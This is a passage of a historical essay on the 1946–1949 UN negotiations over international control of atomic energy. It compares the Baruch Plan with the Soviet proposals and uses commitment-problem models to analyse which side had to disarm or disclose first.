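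There is better evidence that Baruch believed in the demand than that he made it only to provoke a refusal. He argued for penalties in private for weeks before the speech, and Hancock's note of 5 April shows that the delegation was already worried about what would happen after a violation. Baruch's first idea, general disarmament, would have asked more of the United States than the plan he presented. His staff also spent the summer and autumn looking for a legal way around the veto, which is hard to explain if the demand was meant only to be refused.

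Expecting a refusal does not prove bad faith either. Even before Baruch added the penalties, Oppenheimer expected the Soviet system to be incompatible with the plan, but he still wanted to offer the plan as an honest test. Baruch's clause made the test harder to pass. He seems to have thought much more about what would satisfy the Senate and himself than about what the Soviet Union could accept. But the Soviets objected to far more than the clause. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", so dropping the demand about the veto would probably not have won him over.

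## The Soviet counterproposal and the negotiations of 1946 to 1948

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko responded with a three-page draft treaty. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have required every signatory to promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. Each would also have had to destroy its existing weapons, including unfinished bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and at the time only the United States had any.

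The draft left governments to police themselves. It treated any breach as a grave crime against humanity and gave each government six months to pass laws that would punish offenders severely, but it did not provide for inspectors. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser at the talks, calls this "the very opposite of international inspection" in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968). The convention would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it. It would then last indefinitely and bind every country, including those outside the United Nations.

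In a second paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), Gromyko asked the UNAEC to set up two committees. According to Wu, one would recommend ways to exchange scientific information, and the other would study how to make countries comply with the ban, including by sanctions. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto unchanged. Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet policy whom Wu quotes, thought this was "no plan at all". Gromyko had been exact only about what the United States should destroy and when. Nogee's judgment is fair as far as control is concerned, since Gromyko left that whole subject to a proposed committee.

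The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, cabled a week later that the proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue of inspection. He worried that the Soviets would win the moral lead anyway and doubted that a logical refutation would be enough to stop them. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss the control of all weapons.

### The talks of July 1946

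A small subcommittee met informally five times between 1 and 11 July and took no votes, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). Its Australian chairman then listed the disagreements the members still had to settle: whether to ban the bomb in a separate treaty or as part of a general plan of control, what kind of control such a plan needed, and how the system should relate to the United Nations.

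The debate moved to Committee 2, on which all twelve members sat. Gromyko rejected the American proposals there on 24 July, and two days later he defended his own as the practical ones. According to a newspaper report headed *Soviet's Proposal*, he argued that nobody could reconcile producing atomic weapons with the principle that atomic energy was for peaceful purposes only.

The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that on 31 July he clarified that the Soviet plan did not rely on national penalties alone, because the Security Council could also impose sanctions. The Soviet Union could still have vetoed them. He did not change his position on inspection. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

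After the political talks stalled, Committee 2 asked the Scientific and Technical Committee, which had one member from each country, to report on whether effective control of atomic energy was possible. On 6 August, Committee 2 postponed further meetings until it received the report.

### What the scientists and the safeguards study found

The scientists met almost daily in August and had a report ready by the end of the month, but did not formally adopt it until 26 September. They agreed with the American consultants about the raw materials and the overlap between peaceful and military work. They found no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". They did not say whether it was politically feasible and recommended no particular system.

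The vote was unanimous, but the Soviet member recorded a reservation that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete", which made most of its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". He had some reason to say so. Wu points out that most of the information came from the United States, chiefly from two documents it had already published, the Smyth report and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

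On 8 October Committee 2 agreed, again unanimously, to a Canadian proposal to work out what safeguards each stage of production needed. From the middle of the month its members met informally about twice a week, heard experts, and followed the material from the mine onwards. The UN Atomic Energy Commission later adopted their conclusions:

| Stage | Safeguard considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection, with guards, full access and independent weighing and testing |
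| Refineries | The same, plus the right to shut the plant down to clean it out and count the material |
| Small research reactors | A licence and periodic inspection |
| Enrichment plants, plants that extract plutonium, and some reactors | Management by the international agency |

The agency had to manage the plants in the last row partly because inspectors could not reliably account for the material in them. Inspectors can check a factory by comparing the material that goes in with the material that comes out, but nobody could yet do this accurately enough at enrichment and plutonium plants. The study added that even much more accurate accounting would not be enough, because the operations were so dangerous in themselves. It also judged that secret bomb-making itself was almost impossible to detect, so the agency had to prevent anyone from building up a stock of fissile material.

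The study changed the American plan for uranium mines. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed that the Authority own the world's mines, and Baruch had asked for "dominion" over them. The UNAEC now found that inspection could protect a declared mine and that international ownership was not mandatory. On that reading, the Soviet Union could have kept its mines. But the majority still wanted an international agency to run the plants that made fissile material, and in October the Soviet delegation had not yet accepted even regular inspection of those plants.

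### Molotov's attack and the Soviet move on inspection

Some of the Soviet delegation's advisers thought its position was weak. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

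The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". He also proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as its most important part. The Americans replied that he had said nothing about international control.

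Molotov evidently thought the criticism was doing harm. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add a point calling for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The Soviet Union had now accepted international inspection in principle, less than five months after Gromyko presented a treaty with no inspectors. But Molotov placed the new bodies within the Security Council system and did not say what they would be allowed to see.

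On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on the reduction of armaments, with both the United States and the Soviet Union voting for it. The resolution began as an American draft and incorporated most of the wording Molotov wanted. In it, the Assembly urged the UNAEC to finish its work quickly and asked the Security Council to speed up work on one or more conventions that would set up international control and inspection and "include the prohibition of atomic and all other major weapons" of mass destruction.

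The Assembly's resolution did not settle whether the ban or the controls would come first, or whether the Security Council veto would apply, so each side could cite it in support of its own policy. The Americans could point out that the ban was to be one part of a treaty on control, and that the control bodies would get their powers from that treaty. The Soviets could reply that the Assembly had called the ban urgent and had placed the whole system "within the framework of the Security Council", where they had a veto.

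### The vote of 30 December 1946

In November the UNAEC decided to report before the end of the year, when several countries were due to leave the Security Council and therefore the UNAEC. On 5 December Baruch presented findings and recommendations for the report, based on the American plan, without waiting to see whether the new Soviet position on inspection would lead to an agreement. The UNAEC accepted the principles behind them on 20 December, after which the Soviet delegation declined to take part in drafting. The Polish delegate stayed, but he said that no report would help until the permanent members had agreed on the principles.

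The drafters also disagreed over two passages on the veto. One denied a wilful violator any legal right, "by veto or otherwise", to escape the consequences. The other, a Mexican amendment, was meant to stop governments from using a veto to obstruct the control agency's work. The drafters' chairman sent both forward marked as disputed. The final text kept both and put the word "veto" in quotation marks.

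The UN Atomic Energy Commission rejected Gromyko's approach. It said that any system needed a ban on atomic weapons, but that a ban alone would fail because it would neither ensure the peaceful use of atomic energy nor protect the countries that obeyed it. It recommended a single treaty covering the ban, the control agency, the punishment of violators and a timetable for the transition. It also noted that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Baruch's staff had been exploring as a way around the Security Council.

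The UNAEC adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and then sent it to the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Council. In the UNAEC, a simple majority decided and no member had a veto. On the day of the vote, Gromyko again asked for an early convention banning atomic weapons, according to a press report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

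The UNAEC acknowledged that it had considered only in outline how to organise, finance and staff the agency, and what powers the agency would have over research. It had hardly begun to discuss what to do if a country seized a plant.

### The Security Council sends the report back

Gromyko replied on 14 February 1947, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He said that the recommendations were one-sided and came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country. In his view, eight months had been lost because the Americans would not ban the bomb until the whole system of control was ready. He said that work on inspection could and should continue after a ban, but it would take time, and he saw no reason to hold up the ban for it. He argued that countries had already agreed to prohibit gas and bacteriological warfare, so they could do the same for atomic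 weapons.

The comparison was poor. By his own description, those agreements prohibited the use of gas and germs in war. His convention would also have required countries to destroy their atomic weapons and make no more, and other governments would have needed a way to check that they complied.

In March the Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC and asked for a second report. By then Frederick Osborn, a company executive, had replaced Baruch as the American representative. The Soviet delegation proposed twelve amendments that would have changed some basic features of the first report, and the UNAEC did not accept them. Some of the Americans who had designed the plan wanted to give up. Oppenheimer recommended breaking off the talks because he was convinced that the Soviets would never end their secrecy, but according to Wu, American allies discouraged the idea.

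### The Soviet proposals of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented the most detailed plan for control that the Soviet Union offered in these years (UN, *Proposals on atomic energy control*, 1947). A week earlier he had called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the new proposals left every mine and plant in national hands. An International Control Commission, made up of the same countries as the UNAEC, would inspect them. Its inspections would cover everything from mines to power stations at once, and it would recruit its staff internationally.

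The inspectors would have been able to enter any plant that mined, produced, stored or used atomic materials, check its accounts and stocks, and weigh and analyse the material themselves. They could also have demanded information and explanations from governments, and would have drawn up technical rules for the plants. The control commission could have had its own laboratories to keep up with the field, but only for peaceful research.

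The British delegate sent a written list of questions about how this would work. According to Goldschmidt's summary, the Soviets answered that inspectors would make periodic visits at varying intervals, and could make special investigations only when they suspected a breach of the ban on weapons. They could not stay at a plant permanently, because then inspection "would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management". If they found a violation, they could make recommendations to the Security Council.

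This was a real concession compared with June 1946, but the majority had since concluded that even constant inspection was not enough for the most dangerous plants. Periodic visits to an enrichment plant would have left inspectors relying on accounts that the safeguards study had found unreliable. The two sides were closest on mines, where both were now willing to rely on inspection, although the majority wanted guards there as well as visiting inspectors.

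Gromyko still insisted that governments sign the ban on atomic weapons and bring it into force before they concluded the treaty on inspection. The Americans would therefore have had to destroy their bombs before any inspections began.

Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the proposals deserved to be called a plan and would have had great influence a year earlier. He put the chance of a general agreement at "perhaps one in fifty", up from one in ten thousand. The American delegation was less interested. Osborn warned Washington that the UNAEC might send the Security Council two rival plans in September. Joseph Johnson, a State Department official, noted after a telephone call that Osborn expected to defeat the Soviet effort to refer the new proposals to Committee 2, which was doing the detailed work. The UNAEC devoted only a few meetings to the proposals.

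### The second report

Western diplomats and scientists spent most of the period from March to September 1947 filling in the majority's plan. They argued for many sessions about who should own uranium in the ground, and left it with the country where it lay. Most of the other open questions they settled in the agency's favour. It would own the ore as soon as anyone mined it, and all the material made from it, and it would set quotas for how much each country could mine. By September the positions were these:

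| Matter | Soviet proposals | Majority plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that make fissile material | Nations own and run them | The agency owns and runs them |
| Mined uranium | Nations own it | The agency owns it |
| Amount produced | Each nation decides | The agency sets quotas |
| Search for hidden plants | Special investigations when there is suspicion | Broad rights to search in any country |
| Punishment | The Security Council decides, with the veto | No veto to protect a violator |
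| Ban on weapons | In force before the treaty on inspection | Part of the treaty on control |

The majority's proposals for quotas and the ownership of mined uranium were further from the Soviet position than the first report had been, which is hard to see as bargaining. Goldschmidt recalls that the Western experts had become convinced that atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands. He adds that the Americans never considered carrying out the plan without the Soviet Union and knew that the work was unrealistic.

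The UNAEC adopted its second report on 10 and 11 September, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). Ten members voted in favour and Poland abstained again, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, decided not to consider the report.

### Deadlock, 1948

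Canada, China, France and Britain prepared a joint statement on the Soviet proposals in the spring, which Goldschmidt helped draft. They objected that the scheme would not prevent countries from diverting material, could not detect secret plants and had no provision for prompt enforcement. They also thought it unrealistic to expect any nation to give up atomic weapons without assurance that others would be prevented from making them. On 5 April 1948 the majority rejected the Soviet proposals by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt later wondered whether he had helped ruin a unique chance.

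In its third report, the UNAEC said that it had reached an impasse and that further negotiation at its level would serve no useful purpose. The majority asked for the talks to be suspended. Goldschmidt dates the report to 17 May, Wu to 7 May. By then the UNAEC and its committees had met more than 200 times.

The Soviet side opposed suspending the UNAEC's work, according to Security Council records. On 16 June Gromyko told the Council that the commission had had quite enough time at least to conclude a convention banning atomic weapons. On 22 June Dmitri Manuilsky said that the proposal to suspend work would wreck the Assembly's resolutions of 1946. He represented Ukraine, which had replaced Poland on the Council and was a Soviet republic with its own UN seat.

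That month the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution to approve the three reports. Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly, where the Soviet Union had no veto. The proposal passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, according to the US State Department. By the end of June Osborn had agreed with the British and Canadian delegations on a resolution asking the Assembly to approve the majority's findings.

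In September, before that vote, the Soviet Union made another proposal: the five permanent members would cut their armed forces by a third within a year, the Assembly would recommend a ban on atomic weapons, and an international body under the Security Council would supervise both. In the debate that followed, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, dropped the demand that the ban come before the controls and said both could take effect at the same time. He still rejected the majority's plan for ownership and wanted the control body kept within the framework of the Council. According to the Wilson Center, a draft directive of November 1948 instructed the Soviet delegation to treat the proposed production quotas as useless without a ban on weapons.

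The General Assembly approved the majority plan that November by 40 votes to six, with four abstentions, but the vote was not binding. Wu thinks its value lay more in propaganda than in any prospect of cooperation.

The Assembly also insisted that the UNAEC go on meeting, although the commission's majority wanted to suspend the talks. The meetings soon deteriorated, and after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in September 1949, there was no longer an American monopoly to negotiate over. In October the five permanent members and Canada, which had been holding separate consultations, reported that their differences were fundamental. In November the Assembly agreed to suspend the UNAEC's work. A year later the United States proposed merging it with the UN commission on conventional armaments, and in January 1952 the Assembly dissolved the UNAEC and created a Disarmament Commission to deal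 with both atomic and conventional weapons.

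## Which side had to give something up first

By the end of 1946, the American and Soviet governments both said that atomic weapons should be eliminated and that an international body should check that nobody made more. They disagreed about whether disarmament or inspection should come first, and either order left one side exposed.

Moscow wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, but the Soviet Union might then have continued its own bomb program in secret and become the only country with any. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to let foreigners map its uranium first, but the United States might then have taken the maps and kept its bombs. A monopolist that offers to share has this problem even when it is sincere, because its rival cannot see its intentions.

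### The order of steps in the three texts

The five consultants had not wanted to write about the transition. Wu relates that in their first draft they said only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. They thought that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union and give the plan a "made-in-America stamp". Bush, Conant and Groves insisted that they cover it. Bush argued that the army had shrunk so fast that the bomb was now the main source of American military power, so giving it up in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson saw the early stages as a test, in which the organisation would go on to the next stage if everyone was "playing pool" and stop if anyone showed bad faith. The consultants gave in, partly because someone else would have written the chapter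 if they had refused.

In that chapter, Barnard and colleagues said that the plan fixed very little of the order in which its steps had to happen. The Authority had to begin with raw materials, because everything else depended on them. Governments could choose the order of most of the other steps. The consultants wrote that the timing might be "decisive for the acceptability" of the controls but would not affect whether the controls worked. They therefore left the negotiators to settle the question most likely to determine whether the Soviets accepted the plan.

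The United States would have moved first in one respect, by explaining secret theory to the other delegations during the UN talks. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. The United States would then have shared most of the remaining science when the Authority was set up, production know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. None of the early disclosures would have reduced the American stock of bombs, ore or plants.

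| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | The United States discloses some theory; the Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | The United States discloses what the talks require; the Authority surveys the world's ore | Governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Middle | The Authority takes over production plants and receives the know-how | The Authority takes over dangerous activities stage by stage | Governments pass laws to punish violators |
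| End | The Authority takes over weapons research; the date for ending bomb production is open | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock once controls and punishments are working | A committee's proposals for making countries comply take effect, with no date set |

The American delegation had still not settled the plan's last stage when it met senior officers on 22 August 1946. According to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation to the Atomic* (1946), Admiral Turner pointed out that the country had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. Groves said the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. On that estimate, the United States would have kept its bombs until at least 1951, two years after the Soviet Union tested its own.

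The officers also discussed who would decide that a stage was complete. General Kenney suggested the Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the Security Council's five permanent members. He favored it because it reported to the Council, so the veto would survive. The United States could then have blocked the stage at which it gave up its bombs, even though Baruch was demanding at the time that the Soviet Union give up its veto over punishment.

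### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace sent Truman a letter about this issue on 23 July. Truman had asked for it, and in a note now at the Truman Library (1946) he recalled telling his staff that he had received "a great political document".

Wallace thought the Soviet Union had only two cards in the negotiation: the United States did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got, or how much uranium and thorium the country had. By his account, the American plan asked Moscow "to reveal her only two cards immediately", after which Washington would decide whether to continue the game. The editors' notes to Roosevelt's *Eleanor Roosevelt to William Schafer* (1946) quote this passage and his proposed remedy, to disclose information and destroy the bombs at a specified date. According to a press report, Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, he favoured seeking an accord even though the Soviets might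 prefer to stall until they had caught up.

The letter reached the newspapers on 18 September, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation two days later. Baruch met Wallace at the end of the month and then attacked him at a press conference on 2 October. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported Baruch's claim that Wallace had admitted his errors in private but refused to sign a statement saying so. The notes to Baruch's *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946) record that Wallace did not believe he had misread anything. He replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the deadlock.

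The Americans answered that the treaty would fix the sequence, so the United States would not be free to stop when it liked. The delegation's first memorandum said that the Authority's charter should state when, and under what conditions, countries would outlaw atomic weapons. Hancock said much the same in private at the August meeting. American leaders also objected to disarming first. Truman had written to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. In an October speech, which Wu quotes, Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament".

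Baruch was right about the formal proposal, but Wallace had reason to be suspicious, because Acheson's committee had written in March that the American government would decide for itself when to stop making bombs, and the American delegation never offered a date instead. When the Soviets asked for one, they were told that the United States would give up its bombs once the safeguards gave everyone security. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's 1948 report repeated word for word what its first report had said about stages.

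Wallace's specified date also had a defect, since it would arrive whether or not the controls were working. If the United States gave up its bombs only when a condition was met, it would be protected against that, but whoever judged the condition could delay for as long as they liked. The consultants had mentioned both methods, suggesting that the charter might make some steps wait for a set number of years or until the Authority certified that it had raw materials under control.

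### Bikini, bomb production and the law of August 1946

The United States kept making bombs during the talks, as the plan allowed. It also tested two at Bikini atoll. An Army Air Forces bomber dropped the first on 1 July, as the UNAEC's subcommittee was beginning its informal meetings. The second exploded underwater on 25 July, the day after Gromyko rejected the American proposals, and drenched the target ships in radioactive spray.

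Wallace's *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), an abridged text of the July letter, listed the tests and the continued production alongside a military budget of $13 billion, new long-range bombers and a search for air bases around the world. Wallace asked how Americans would feel if the Russians had the bomb and the bases and the United States had neither. He thought other countries must conclude that the United States was "only paying lip service to peace".

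The Soviets could learn little about American intentions from continued bomb production in the summer of 1946. A government that meant to keep its bombs permanently would have gone on making them, but so would one that meant to give them up in 1951 and wanted insurance until then. The Soviets would have learned more from a halt, because a government planning to keep its lead would have been reluctant to order one. Bush and Groves had suggested something close to a halt in November 1945, when they proposed storing the explosive material as metal bars.

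On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the American programme under a civilian commission. The act restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. It also prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain and Canada, the wartime partners, lost their access. The Baruch Plan was still legally possible, because any later treaty approved by the Senate would override the act. But the act made it harder for the United States to offer small disclosures as a gesture before a treaty, and it showed the Soviets that any concession by Truman's negotiators would have to get past Congress.

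### A numerical example

Some invented numbers show how much trust each order requires. Call the country with the bomb the leader and its rival the follower. Suppose the follower gains 10 if the whole deal goes through. If the leader quits after the survey, the follower has exposed its ore and perhaps its factories for nothing, and loses 8. If it refuses the deal and builds its own bomb, it gets 3. When p is the chance that the leader quits, the follower accepts a deal that starts with the survey only if

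10(1 − p) − 8p > 3, which means p < 7/18, or about 39 per cent.

Now let the bombs go first. The leader also gains 10 from a completed deal, but it loses 20 if the follower cheats, because it may then face a hostile country that has the only atomic weapons. If it refuses, it keeps an advantage worth 6. When q is the chance that the follower cheats, the leader accepts only if

10(1 − q) − 20q > 6, which means q < 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

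Both countries would rather complete the deal than go without it, but it can still fail under either order. The American order requires the follower to be at least 61 per cent sure that the leader won't quit, while the Soviet order requires the leader to be at least 87 per cent sure of the follower. With these numbers the American order needs less trust, but that depends on what the survey would reveal. If the follower expected to lose 30 because the leader would learn where to drop its bombs, the follower would accept only if the chance of the leader quitting was below 17.5 per cent.

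The leader might quit because of what it learns from the survey. Suppose that knowing about the follower's ore and factories is worth 5 to the leader if it keeps its bombs. It then gets 11 by quitting after the survey and 10 by going on. The leader may have been sincere when it signed, but it now has a reason to stop, and the follower can foresee this and refuse.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when some bargain would leave both better off. One answer is that no authority can make states keep their promises, so a state will not accept a bargain that the other side will later have good reason to break. The problem is especially severe when states bargain over a source of power, such as a border fortress. A country that hands over the fortress is weaker afterward, so its rival can demand more.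 American bombs and the secrets of Soviet territory were both sources of power of this kind.

### What smaller steps could fix

Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several of the problems Fearon describes have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. If power shifts slowly enough, the two sides can adjust the bargain as they go. This suggests splitting the exchange into smaller steps.

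Suppose the leader and the follower split the deal into four rounds, and each gives up a quarter of what it has to give in every round. If the leader quits, the follower loses only the latest quarter, or 2 instead of 8, because the leader has matched its earlier concessions. The follower can now accept up to a 7/12 chance (about 58 per cent) that the leader will quit. The leader risks 5 instead of 20, and can accept up to a 4/15 chance (about 27 per cent) that the follower will cheat. Each completed round may also give the two sides some reason to trust each other, as Acheson hoped, although a country that meant to cheat might comply until the round that mattered most.

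The American plan contained the beginnings of such an exchange. Barnard and colleagues suggested that in its earliest days the Authority might keep an interim account of activity at the American production plants, as well as of raw materials. International staff could then have been at Hanford while geologists were in the Urals. At the August meeting Eberstadt proposed that the United States first hold the bombs in trust, then pass them to a UN force, and finally have them destroyed. General Cabell suggested dividing the bombs' parts among several powers so that none could use a bomb alone. The others objected that a great power could veto reassembly, and that bombs in pieces would be useless for quick retaliation. Neither Eberstadt's idea nor Cabell's became an American offer.

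Smaller steps help little when the first one does most of the harm. The follower may have only a few secret atomic sites, and the first quarter of a survey could reveal the one that matters. If that quarter does 6 of the 8 units of harm, the follower can accept at most a 7/16 chance that the other side will quit, or about 44 per cent, barely above the original 39 per cent.

A country also cannot take back a secret it has told. If the talks broke down, the United States could build new bombs, provided that it still had the plants and the fissile material. The Soviet Union could perhaps move a factory, but it could not move a uranium deposit, and the Americans would still know where it was. The United States likewise could not take back its bomb designs once it had shared them, which is one reason it planned to share them last. Negotiators cannot make such disclosures reversible, but they can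 schedule them late or offer a lot in return.

The two sides could not even agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. In 1947, Wu recounts, the Soviets proposed an amendment that called for destroying finished and unfinished weapons but did not say what should happen to the material inside. The American delegate replied that this material was the real danger. Both sides agreed that nobody should destroy the material, since it could fuel reactors.

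### How long the monopoly would last

What the leader could keep by refusing depended on how long it expected to be the only country with the bomb. Wu reports that American estimates of when the Soviets would have one ranged from 5 to 25 years. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the situation would change profoundly within "five to twenty years", which covers most of that range.

Truman's cabinet had been just as divided in the autumn of 1945. Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, doubted that Russia could build a bomb and believed Americans had a unique genius for technology, according to the archive summary *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Wallace told Truman that no substantial scientific secret was holding other countries back, according to *Pages 76-78 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*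 (2023). In his message to Congress that October, quoted in Time's *Heads Up*, Truman said that foreign research could catch up with American theory "in time", a phrase that set no date.

The earlier example shows why the date mattered. Suppose the leader's advantage of 6 comes from a twenty-year monopoly worth 0.3 a year.

| Expected length of the monopoly | Value of keeping it | Highest chance of cheating the leader can accept |
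|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6 | 13% |
| 10 years | 3 | 23% |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 29% |

A leader that expects its monopoly to last four years can take more than twice the risk that a leader expecting twenty years can. The table probably understates the difference, because it leaves out the arms race that would follow the monopoly.

A short monopoly has the opposite effect on the follower, because building alone is worth more to a follower that expects to have its own bomb soon. If that value rises from 3 to 6, the highest chance of quitting that the follower can accept falls from 39 per cent to 22. The Soviet government knew far more about its own programme than Washington did. So the Americans who believed Groves saw little need to make concessions, while Stalin had reason to think he would soon not need any. Wu suggests that the mistaken American estimates encouraged Washington to believe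 it could get control on its own terms, and that progress on the Soviet bomb probably made Moscow less willing to compromise.

### Preventive war

A few people drew a harsher conclusion from the prospect of a Soviet bomb. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Two months later he signed the letter recommending the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Later that year the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for pressing the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war, because he expected the Soviets to give way. Under his proposal, the threat of force would make the Soviet Union open up first, whether or not it believed American promises.

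Powell's argument explains why a country that is losing its lead might be tempted to fight. In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 a year for two years. If the leader fights now, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything for both years, which is worth 1.8 before subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, the follower can offer it everything this year, but next year both will have bombs and the leader can hold out for only about half. Waiting is worth 1.5 at most, so the leader does better to fight if its losses would be less than 0.3. The follower could promise to take less than half next year, but would have no reason to keep that promise. If the leader could still hold out for 80 per cent next year, waiting would be worth 1.8, and it would gain nothing by fighting even if the war caused it no losses.

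Wallace attacked the idea in his July letter as "not only immoral, but stupid". He accepted that the United States might destroy the main Soviet cities, but he expected the Red Army to occupy all of continental Europe at once, and he asked whether Americans would then bomb the cities of Europe too. In terms of the example, he thought the loss from war would be far greater than 0.3. The chance of winning was also much lower than the advocates supposed, because they did not know how few bombs there were, or that none would be ready for use in April 1947.

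Wallace added that Americans would fight such a war only under a dictatorship. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast a week later and called it a weapon of dictators.

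## Why the Soviet Union refused, and whether agreement was possible

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made a Soviet atomic bomb the state's highest priority. The UNAEC did not exist yet, and nobody had offered him a plan for international control. Throughout the talks of 1946 to 1948, the Soviet delegates represented a government that was already building a bomb as fast as it could. Historians agree on this but disagree about whether any American offer could have persuaded Stalin to stop.

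### The Soviet bomb programme

The Soviet atomic programme was small before Hiroshima. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian estimates that it had about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer, and says that in May Beria and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work, asked Stalin for 400 more. Soviet leaders had not hurried, although spies had told them a good deal about the Manhattan Project by then. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's 1994 history of the programme, Beria suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources.

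The August decree created a special committee to oversee the bomb and a directorate to manage the plants. In January 1946, the month the General Assembly created the UNAEC, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them finding and mining uranium. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project. The country was paying for it while recovering from a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people.

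Kurchatov at first promised a bomb in 1947. The Soviet Union did not test one until 1949, but Stalin could not have known about the delay in the summer of 1946, when Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan. The Soviet government may well have expected to have its own bomb within about a year. It started its first experimental reactor in December 1946, the same month the UNAEC endorsed the American approach.

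The programme's main weakness was its uranium supply. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough ore, and it did not discover until 1946 how much there was in the mountains of its occupation zone in Germany. The American plan began with a survey of the world's ore, which would have shown Washington how much the Soviet bomb depended on mines outside the Soviet Union.

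### Stalin's instructions to his negotiators

Stalin usually settled foreign policy in conversations that nobody recorded. Pechatnov (1999) explains in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* that some of Stalin's instructions survive only because he and Molotov were often apart and had to send cables.

One such exchange took place in September 1945, when Molotov was in London for the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers. The United States and Britain refused to discuss a peace treaty with Romania until it broadened its pro-Soviet government. Stalin told Molotov to "make no concessions" and not to worry if the conference ended without major decisions. Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw this toughness as the best way to reduce the value of the American bomb. The cables he quotes on Romania do not mention the bomb, so this is his inference, though a reasonable one.

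Similarly, Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin wanted to build a bomb quickly and, until he had one, to stop the Americans from gaining any diplomatic advantage from theirs. Stalin's own remarks are more direct evidence of this. He accused Molotov of being too soft on the West, and said that if the Allies thought they could intimidate the Soviet Union, they would keep doing it. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

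The most useful recent release of documents on the UN talks came in 2020, when the Wilson Center published cables that the historian Sergey Radchenko had obtained from Stalin's papers. Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly in November 1946 and addressed Stalin by the code name Druzhkov. The cables show that Stalin approved the offer of international inspection that month. His only comment was that the inspection of atomic energy should be kept separate from the inspection of general disarmament, because the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

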